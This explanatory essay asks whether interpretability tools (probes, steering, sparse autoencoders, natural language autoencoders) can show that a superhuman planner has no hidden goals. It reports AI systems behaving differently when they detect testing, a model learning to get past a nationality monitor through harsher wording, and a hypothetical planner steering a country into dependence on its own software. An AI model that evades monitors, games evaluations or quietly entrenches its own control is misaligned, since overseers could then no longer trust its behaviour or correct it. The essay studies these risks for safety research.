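# Whether interpretability can establish that a superhuman planner has no hidden goals

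## What is a hidden goal, and why look for one inside the planner?

Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal workings to explain what it computes and why. One of its more ambitious proposed uses is to check AI systems that plan better than people do. If nobody can judge such a system's plans on their merits, perhaps researchers can examine its internal workings and establish that it pursues no goal except the one its developers gave it.

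Suppose a government asks an AI system for a thirty-year programme to rebuild the country's heavy industry. The plan names sites for four hundred plants, an order for building them, a new power grid and changes to the tax code. Engineers can check that a given furnace would work, and economists can check some of the forecasts for the first few years. But nobody can work out how the whole plan will have changed the country by year twenty-five, including who will control the grid, who will be able to switch off what, and whether some supplier will have become impossible to replace. This system is a superhuman planner, an AI system that makes better plans than any human in the relevant domain. Its programme is an unverifiable plan, one whose consequences its overseers cannot work out well enough to judge it on its merits.

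*AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this predicament is unavoidable with such a planner. People want the planner because it knows that some sequence of actions leads to the result they want, and they don't know this themselves. If they could trace every effect of the sequence beforehand, the planner would be weaker than they are in that domain. Yudkowsky compares this to showing an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study the full design and still not see why the air comes out cold. The argument is too strong as a general rule, since a mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. It fits the industrial programme better, because the programme's effects pass through a whole economy over decades and no short check exists.

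Eric Drexler objects to picturing the planner as a single opaque system. In his "open agency" model, several AI systems propose plans, independent critics compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps under fixed budgets. He gives building a factory as an example of a suitable task, and he would treat a badly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. This arrangement would catch many problems, but critics able to follow the industrial programme to year twenty-five would have to be roughly as capable as the planner, and the government would then have to trust the critics instead. Either way, whoever signs the plan is trusting some AI system's competence and aims. Past successes can be evidence of competence, but the aims are harder to establish.

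### Hidden goals and their neighbours

A hidden goal is an outcome that a system's choices aim at, that its developers did not intend, and that its behaviour in tests does not reveal. The industrial planner would have one if it chose sites, suppliers and grid design so that after twenty years the country could not run without it, even though each choice had a respectable engineering reason. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a small example that researchers built deliberately. In this version of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5, one concealed motive drives dozens of odd but easily observed habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips.

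Many bad outcomes involve no hidden goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Better information would have prevented this error. The paper distinguishes such errors from misuse, where a user instructs the system to do harm. If an official with a grudge asks the planner to ruin a rival's region and it obeys, the harmful aim is the official's. The paper uses "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Hidden goals are only part of this category, which also includes learned "instinctive" biases and harm done openly.

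A known bias also differs from a hidden goal. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, sometimes with harmful results, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that developers can measure flattery with ordinary behavioural tests and train against it. They worry more about strategic deception, which they define as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". For example, a system might pretend to be helpful in testing and act differently once in use. They distinguish this from reflexive behaviour. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining opens doors, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe.

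A goal can stay hidden without any deception, because the tests never reached a situation in which it mattered. A goal hidden by deception is worse, because the system is then working against the tests.

### Why good behaviour under test does not settle it

Testing the planner on many problems is a reliable check for hidden goals only if it behaves in tests much as it does in use. Current models, however, can often tell an evaluation from real deployment, an ability that *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) calls evaluation awareness.

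Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about which kind it was reading. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly picked real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. These results show what models can do when asked, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. However, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, recount that an outside evaluator has already declined to issue a verdict on one leading model's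 alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turns this worry into a theorem. It assumes that testers see a system in only a finite set of situations, and that the systems they might be testing can let their behaviour depend on cues that accompany testing. It also assumes that two of these possible systems have different goals but act identically in every tested situation and differently in some untested one. Then no test of this kind can tell the two apart, however the testers score it. The probability of any record the testers might collect depends on their procedure, the cues, and what the system does in the tested situations. These are the same for both systems, so every possible record is equally likely under either, and a verdict based on the records alone can distinguish them no better than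 a coin toss.

Put this way, the result is close to a tautology, because it follows almost directly from the assumption that such a pair exists. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and claims no universal impossibility. It does show that a defender of pure testing would have to give some reason to think that training could not produce the bad member of the pair.

In a toy simulation, two agents with different goals fail at nearly the same rate in testing but at very different rates in deployment. Each agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid with deadly lava on it. Blue guardrails always line the bridge in the 1,000 test layouts but appear only half the time in the simulated deployment. The first agent avoids lava everywhere. The second aims to save steps, taking the safe path where guardrails are dense and cutting across where they are sparse. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent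 failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

Santos-Grueiro also built the trick into a real, small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. He trained it to print a refusal label when he told it in its opening instructions that it was being evaluated, and a compliance label when he told it that it was deployed. It did so on every held-out prompt. When he reworded those statements without changing their meaning, the share of correct labels fell to 15.9%. This switch was crude enough that a tester who varied the wording would have noticed something was wrong, but we can't safely assume that a superhuman planner's behaviour would depend on exact wording in the same way.

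More realistic tests do help, and the same paper derives a bound on how much:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference between the probability of any set of actions in testing and its probability in use, and I is the information, in nats, that the context carries about whether the system is being tested or used. A fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. If the context carries no such information, the system cannot behave differently in the two cases. But the bound guarantees that V is at most one percentage point only if I is at most 0.00005, and a model that can tell test transcripts from real ones as well as those that Li and colleagues examined has far more information than that.

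The theorem covers only evidence from behaviour, so looking inside the planner offers a way round it. Two systems that act differently in even one situation must differ inside. The corner-cutting agent has to detect how dense the guardrails are and change its behaviour accordingly, which the careful agent doesn't need to do. Santos-Grueiro mentions interpretability as a possible route, but adds that it remains an open problem to show that an internal pattern reflects robust alignment rather than a habit tied to the test.

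### What an inspector has to work with

An inspector looking inside a neural network finds two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces while the network processes one input. For example, a toy network that predicts steel output from ore might have a single weight, 3, so an input of 10 tonnes would produce an activation of 30. The inspector has all the weights from the start, but activations exist only for the inputs that somebody runs.

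A feature is a pattern in activations, usually a direction, that researchers take to stand for one concept. In a common example, language models represent words as lists of numbers, and taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if royalty and gender were separate directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Toy Models of Superposition* but acknowledge that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. They consider three definitions without firmly committing to any.

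The same paper explains why features are hard to pick out. In one experiment, the researchers gave a tiny network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each was rarely active, it also stored extra features, at closer angles. This caused some interference, so one feature switching on looked like its neighbours switching on faintly. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition.

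Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An activation at the end of a line of verse might become a lot of "rhymes with habit", a little of "small animal", and none of the many thousands of other entries. A person or another model still has to work out what each entry means, and the dictionary can lack some features.

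When the inspector already knows what to look for, a simpler tool is a probe, a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. Heidari and colleagues built one for evaluation awareness from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said something like "You are talking to a real user" and the other something like "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activation lay along that direction. In all six open models they tried, the probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of evaluation awareness.

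A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing what changes. When Heidari and colleagues steered activations towards "evaluation", models talked more about being in a test, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Other steering experiments, cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, changed how readily models complied with harmful requests.

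The newest tools describe activations in words. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models: one turns an activation into text, and the other rebuilds the activation from the text alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested theirs on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the autoencoder's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time.

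Anthropic used the same tool to look for signs of evaluation awareness (suspicion of being tested) that did not appear in its models' output. The explanations showed such signs 16% of the time in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, for 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% of the time in real use. However, these explanations can be wrong. The one for the rabbit couplet included a line about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Anyone can catch that error by rereading the prompt, but there is no such record for checking whether an explanation has invented a motive.

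### Present, absent, or none at all

Suppose an inspector uses these tools to examine the industrial planner. The inspector might find evidence of a particular goal, for instance that the planner favours designs that leave the grid dependent on its own software. One well-confirmed finding like this would give the government good reason to refuse the plan.

The result might instead support the claim that this particular goal is absent. In that case, the inspector knows which goal to look for, can build a probe for it, and can ask how often the probe would have detected such a goal if it were there.

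The claim that the planner has no harmful goal of any kind is much more ambitious. It covers dependence on the software along with every aim that nobody on the inspecting team has thought of, and perhaps some that people have no word for. If inspectors ruled out the software goal, the government still wouldn't know whether the planner was steering the country towards, say, the largest possible stockpile of refined copper. A government that intends to sign a thirty-year programme it cannot check, based on what an inspector found inside the planner, needs to know that the planner has no harmful goal at all, and this is the claim at issue.

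## Does a planner store its goal where it could be read?

An inspector can read a planner's goal only if some part of the planner represents it. A thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, and turning it changes what the whole device works towards. A goal that some part of the system represents is explicit. A bacterium behaves much as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but it does this through many separate reactions to food, heat and poisons, and nothing in it represents descendants. Its goal is tacit, meaning that it exists only as a regularity in what the bacterium does. A planner's hidden goal could be explicit or tacit.

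### Goals that an inspector could locate and exchange

Conventional chess engines have explicit goals. One part of the program, the search, lists the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on for several turns. Another part, the scoring function, gives each resulting position a number, and the engine plays the move that leads to the best number it can force. If a programmer replaced the scoring function with one that counted the engine's own pawns, the same search would choose moves that kept as many of them as possible.

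Suppose the industrial planner drafted many programmes, predicted the effects of each, and scored them with a formula such as 0.7 × steel output + 0.3 × employment. An inspector who found this formula could see whether it had a third term that rewarded dependence on the planner's own software, and could delete that term.

Nobody writes such a formula into a neural network, but training might produce something equivalent. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes "retargeting the search", which assumes that the network contains a general search process that takes a target as an input, and that its internal concepts correspond well enough to human ones. Developers would find the search process and the network's concept for whatever they want it to pursue, then set that concept as the target. This would overwrite whatever goal was there, so they wouldn't have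 to prove that the network had no bad goal. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Commenters on the essay doubted that trained networks would contain such a search. One argued that a model limited to 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of its skill would lie in how it came up with those plans.

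This objection matters for hidden goals. Suppose the industrial planner drafts ten programmes and scores them only on steel and jobs, but training has given it a habit of putting its own software in charge of the grid in every draft. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the scoring formula, yet the country would become dependent on the software whichever programme was chosen.

Another commenter pointed to Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its search is general, but its speed comes from shortcuts that only help with winning. If someone changed its scoring function to reward keeping as many pawns as possible, it would do so rather poorly unless they also replaced those shortcuts and recomputed its table of solved endgames.

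Defenders of the idea replied that many shortcuts don't depend on the goal. For example, a program can estimate distances in a maze by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line, whatever the destination. They also pointed out that people constantly retarget themselves. The same person can find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice and then work out how to ship books abroad by Christmas. The first sceptic eventually accepted that a trained system could work this way, but still expected real ones to rely mostly on habits suited to their training, with search playing a minor part.

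### Goals that nothing inside represents

Daniel Dennett gave a well-known example of a tacit goal. The designer of one chess program complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because opponents could count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the rival program explicitly represented this goal. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen, which would look quite different from one another to someone inspecting the program.

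The program might build the goal while it runs. Suppose it has a rule to bring out whichever piece currently has the highest rating, and early in the game this is usually the queen. The goal of moving the queen early would then appear in the program's memory during an opening, but not in its code. Cummins finds this case boring because the goal is explicit once the program is running. The case matters more to an inspector of neural networks, who would have to run the right inputs to see the goal in the activations.

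The tendency could also come from the order in which the program considers its pieces. It might start with the weakest and move on to stronger ones only if it finds no acceptable move. Its scoring rule might reward aggression, which suits the middle of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program would keep rejecting moves by its weaker pieces until it reached the queen. An inspector could discover this by tracing the program step by step, but not by looking for a part that represents the goal.

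In the hardest case, half of the explanation lies outside the program. Cummins imagines that the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them until it can save its knights only by bringing out the queen. He compares this to directions to his house, such as "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." The directions lead there, but nobody can work out where the house is without a map or the streets themselves. To find such a tendency in the industrial planner, inspectors would need a model of how suppliers, ministries and voters would respond to its plan over thirty years. With that model, they could judge the plan on its merits and would have much less need to look inside the planner.

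It's debatable whether this last tendency is a goal. Cummins calls it an unintended artefact, and says that any goal here belongs to the opponent. One way to decide is to block the usual route to the result and see whether the system finds another. If opponents stopped attacking the knights, this program wouldn't bring its queen out. A planner that made the country dependent on one supplier only because that supplier was cheap would stop when the price went up, whereas a planner with a tacit goal of dependence would find another way to create it.

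Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes an even more extreme system, a machine that can carry on any hour-long typed conversation by looking up its replies. People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list all the strings in which one side talks sensibly. The machine finds the strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random, and types its next sentence. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his appeal to internal processes and emphasizes the machine's linguistic behaviour instead.

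Block was writing about intelligence, but a similar machine could serve a goal. Its table could pair every possible description of a country with an industrial programme, and whoever filled it in could make sure every programme left the country dependent on a certain supplier. The table would advance this goal as reliably as a planner that pursued it deliberately, although nothing in the machine would represent the goal or compare outcomes. Nobody could build the whole table, because even if just 100 yes-or-no facts described a country, it would need 2<sup>100</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. But a network could learn stock responses to common situations, and these could advance a goal that the network doesn't represent.

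Goals are harder to find in language models because much of what they work towards comes from their instructions. The same weights can help one user cut the cost of steel and another save jobs at a steelworks. A harmful goal might also come from something the planner reads, such as a ministry file saying that the government means to replace it. Inspectors who had examined its activations on other files wouldn't have found that goal, because it hadn't formed yet. Training could also leave a harmful response in the weights that stays inactive until some rare condition holds, such as the planner's software controlling the whole grid.

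Researchers may see a model's behaviour without knowing whether a goal lies behind it. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications, which a second copy of the model then approved or rejected. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that explicitly mentioned nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned this evasion, or it may only have learned a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say this would need to be investigated. If they're right, an inspector could correctly conclude that the model has no intention to evade the monitor, even though its summaries still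 get past it.

### What researchers have found in networks that plan

These cases show what is possible. Experiments on trained networks give some idea of what actually happens, and the most detailed ones concern chess.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a separate search program, but the researchers studied only the network, which reads a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If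 the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on h4.

The network has a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could test this directly. They altered each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position, but replaced one square's activation with that square's activation from the altered position. In layer 10, replacing the activation for the square where the player's second move from the original position would land (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The same operation on the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the target of the immediate move, would cut it only to about 37%.

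They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the immediate move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type in the network, cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of about 4.5 or more. A probe could tell from the activations where the later move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

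This is good evidence that the network contains a plan, at least in difficult positions. It isn't evidence of a stored goal, and the researchers weren't looking for one, since they already knew that Leela's developers had trained it to win. They also didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, as a search with a scoring function would have to. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it does consider several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

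Leela does have something like a scoring function. Besides the output that chooses moves, its designers gave the network a "value" output, trained to predict who will win. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many positions where the network's chosen move conflicts with its value output. They worked out which move the network would have made at each layer if the later layers had contributed nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the final output, although look-ahead still seemed to work normally. In 97.0% of these cases, the value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

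The network usually played a safer move. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network made a quiet move instead. The researchers found that its late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats. When they steered its activations to put less weight on those threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate, more general set, the same steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right, so the steering must have done more than recover answers the network had already found.

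This caution looks a lot like a small tacit goal. Nobody intended it to take priority over winning, no labelled part of the network holds it, and it often decides the move. But the researchers had a lot of help finding it. They could see from the moves that the network was avoiding sacrifices, and they measured its caution with formulas that chess programmers had written by hand. They also had known right answers for thousands of positions, and nobody has such answers for thirty-year industrial programmes.

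Researchers including Bush and Taufeeque have also found planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. According to *Searching for Goals*, an undated write-up of experiments on another game-playing agent, the Sokoban agent carries out a bidirectional search, working forwards from the current position and backwards from the desired one. The researchers found a plan but no separately stored goal. There is no practical way in Sokoban to test whether the search would accept a different target, because the marked squares are part of the puzzle and the agent receives its target with every new board.

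Mini and colleagues (2023) came closer to finding a goal, in an agent that solves mazes. According to the write-up, the agent represented a feature that only partly matched the goal it was trained to pursue, and changing this representation altered its behaviour. An inspector would hope to find evidence like this, because it links a representation of the wrong target to what the agent does.

*Searching for Goals* tried to do the same in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, where a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a network of about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps. The experimenters trained probes to detect which of several likely goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained only on the agent's view of the game. For example, if a player has just collected everything needed to make a tool,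 an onlooker can guess what comes next from the game alone. Steering the agent with the directions the probes had learned didn't make it pursue other goals.

Changing the agent's weights worked much better. The experimenters retrained copies of the agent with a reward for a single task, such as killing cows, and then copied only the weights that had changed most back into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original do as well on the task as the retrained copy. A tiny change can therefore redirect an agent, since 500 weights are 0.01% of this network. But the retraining may have created the goal of killing cows, so the result doesn't show that those weights already held it. The experimenters think the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which retraining strengthens, and no long-range reasoning that could be directed at an arbitrary goal. The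 method also can't reveal a goal that nobody has thought of, because the experimenter has to name the goal before looking for it.

Language models also plan, at least over a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5 already represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the study on Claude Opus 4.6 and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the model's plan, which worked about half the time. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may have its main effect at a different layer, that it may be spread over several words, or that their tool may have reconstructed it imperfectly.

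The rabbit example also shows a plan rather than a goal. The goal of writing a rhyming couplet came from the prompt, so nobody had to look for it. In a toy setting, the same researchers also changed Opus 4.6's apparent view of which responses would earn a reward. This is closer to a goal, but a model can represent what its graders reward without aiming for it, just as a student can know what an examiner likes without caring about it.

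### One policy, many goals

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that inspectors couldn't deduce a planner's goal from its behavior alone, even if they knew what it would do in every possible situation. They model any agent as a combination of a reward, which assigns a value to each outcome, and a planning rule, which turns the reward into choices.

Suppose that whenever the industrial planner can choose between an open control system for the grid, which any engineer can maintain, and a closed one that only the planner can run, it chooses the closed one. At least three combinations fit:

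| Reading of the planner | Reward for closed | Reward for open | Planning rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Take the highest reward | Closed |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest reward | Closed |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Take the closed system, whatever the reward | Closed |

On the first reading the planner likes closed systems, on the second it dislikes them but always picks what it likes least, and on the third it doesn't care. The same construction works for any set of choices, however large. This goes further than Santos-Grueiro's theorem, which was about two systems that behave differently somewhere outside the tests. Here all three readings fit the same behaviour everywhere, so more testing can't distinguish them.

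It's tempting to dismiss the odd readings as needlessly complicated, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't rule them out. Write π for the planner's policy, meaning the full list of what it would do in each situation, and K for the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Anyone who has a program for π can add a few lines to get a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else, and a few more to get a rule that takes the highest reward. Flipping both gives the anti-rational reading, and a rule that ignores the reward and outputs π gives the indifferent one. So for each of these combinations of a planning rule p and a reward R,

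K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + c

where c is a small constant that doesn't depend on the policy. No combination can be much shorter than this, because anyone who has a combination that fits can compute π from it. The odd readings are therefore almost as simple as any reading could be. A more sensible one, such as that the planner wants cheap steel but underrates the risk of relying on one supplier, may well be longer.

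Looking inside the planner removes some of this ambiguity. The indifferent reading fits a lookup table well, but it poorly describes a network like Leela's, which represents later moves and chooses differently when researchers alter those representations. The anti-rational reading remains possible, but it matters little, because a network that gives the closed system −1 and picks the lowest score behaves the same as one that gives it 1 and picks the highest. Inspectors would need to know whether the network prefers high or low scores only if they wanted to change the target or give the scores to another system.

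The difference between a preference and a mistake matters much more. Leela's moves alone would fit either a network that aims to play cautiously and does so flawlessly, or one that aims to win and is sometimes too cautious. Sandmann and colleagues have evidence for the second. The value output usually favoured the winning move, and when they ran the search that generates Leela's training examples on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search went to the correct move. Leela's training would therefore have taught it the winning move if these positions had come up. But this evidence depends on knowing the training target and having an output that the designers labelled as the chance of winning. Inspectors of a planner built from a language model couldn't count on finding such an output.

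A planner's choices also depend on what it believes. Block recalls an argument by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach about someone who wants an ice cream cone. He will reach for the object in front of him only if he believes it is an ice cream cone and not, say, a tube of axle grease. The industrial planner might choose closed control systems because it wants control of the grid, or because it believes open ones break down.

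Smith and colleagues think that questions like this about current language models are difficult at best and may not have a definite answer. They suggest changing a model's beliefs and watching how its behaviour changes. In this case, inspectors could give the planner convincing evidence that open systems are more reliable, use a probe to check that its activations reflect this, and see whether it still chose closed ones. If it did, and they had ruled out other reasons such as cost, they would have fairly good evidence that it preferred closed systems for their own sake or for the control they bring. Inspectors could run this test only for a preference that somebody already suspected.

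## Can every feature of a model be listed and checked?

One way around this limit would be to list everything the planner represents and check each item, an ambition researchers call enumerative safety. An inspector might find a feature for "towns that can't switch suppliers", discover that it influences where the planner puts the plants, and so catch a goal that nobody on the team had suspected.

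Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out the idea in 2022, in the paper that explained superposition. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but it was unclear how anyone could show this. A list of all the features would provide a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", so researchers could make statements beginning "no feature in this network...". The team also hoped the list would help with "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody has thought to test for.

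A model has too many possible activations to list. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with a layer of 512 neurons. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, the layer would have 2<sup>512</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>154</sup>. But if all these states are combinations of a few thousand features, people can study the features one at a time. The researchers concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features.

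Even a complete list of features would need careful reading. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that any model that knows about the world will represent bad behaviour, so inspectors shouldn't expect a "deception" feature to be missing. They would have to show that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that do a job together. The industrial planner, for example, ought to have a feature for sabotage because it has to protect the grid. Inspectors would want to know that this feature affects where the planner puts the fences but not who gets the keys.

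In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Chris Olah described the aim as being able to say that a model will never deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation it could be in. He called this target "kind of crazy" and worried about features that activate very rarely and make the model behave totally differently. A few months later, in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he wrote that a complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", but described the idea as vague and highly speculative.

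If the government wanted to rely on such a list, four things would have to be true:

1. The list is complete.
2. Each label correctly describes its feature.
3. Harmless features can't combine into a harmful goal.
4. Features keep the same meaning on inputs that nobody has tried.

If any of these is false, every entry on the list could look harmless although the planner has a harmful goal.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

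Most attempts at a list use sparse autoencoders. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activation at each token, which is a word or part of a word. Call one of these activations x. The autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature i in its dictionary is present:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the number bᵢ. Any negative result becomes zero, so a feature can be completely off. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions of the features that are on:

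x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + ...

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + ...)

The squared part is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. The rest is a penalty for switching features on, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is.

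Suppose a layer has only two numbers, its activation is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation perfectly from 3 of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1), or from 5 of (0.6, 0.8) alone. With λ = 1, the losses are 7 and 5, so training favours the single feature. If the model uses that direction for "steelworks", the autoencoder has found it. But the penalty also tends to make features come out weaker than they are. In this example, using 4.5 of the feature instead of 5 lowers the loss to 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75.

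To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is most active.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Until then, nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that large. They trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token. The dictionaries included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, deception and power-seeking.

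Some of these features clearly affect what the model does. In one test, the researchers had Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off the active features one at a time. The five that mattered most to the correct answer, Sacramento, were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. An inspector would want to trace a planner's reasoning this way. But the researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from the deception features, because a model can represent lying without lying itself.

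### Is the list complete?

The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Some of this may be noise. But leaving out a goal that rarely affected the activations would add very little to the average reconstruction error, so training would put little pressure on a dictionary to learn a feature for it.

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features for concepts that they knew the model had. Sonnet could name every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. It almost always had features for chemical elements that people often write about, but lacked them for obscure ones. The researchers found that, roughly, a dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. The largest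 dictionary had only about 12 million working features, since the rest never switched on in a sample of ten million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need around a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens.

A dangerous feature could easily be rarer than that. Suppose one feature of the planner is active on one token in ten billion, and researchers train a dictionary on 8 billion tokens, the number of samples that Bricken and colleagues used. The feature would appear on average 0.8 times, and the probability that it never appears is

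(1 − 10<sup>−10</sup>)<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−0.8</sup> ≈ 0.45

So there is a 45% chance that the feature never appears in the autoencoder's training data, and a 36% chance that it appears exactly once, which is very little to learn from. By the rule above, a dictionary would need about ten billion working features to be likely to include this feature, more than 800 times as many as the largest dictionary for Sonnet.

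A feature for "my software now controls the whole grid" should be rare in ordinary text, so a feature that is active on only one token in ten billion could still matter. Inspectors could write documents describing a country in that situation and run the planner on them, but they would first have to guess the triggering condition, which the list was meant to make unnecessary.

Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. With their methods, finding the features of every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did. They have no estimate of how many features there are, and don't know how they could tell when they had found them all.

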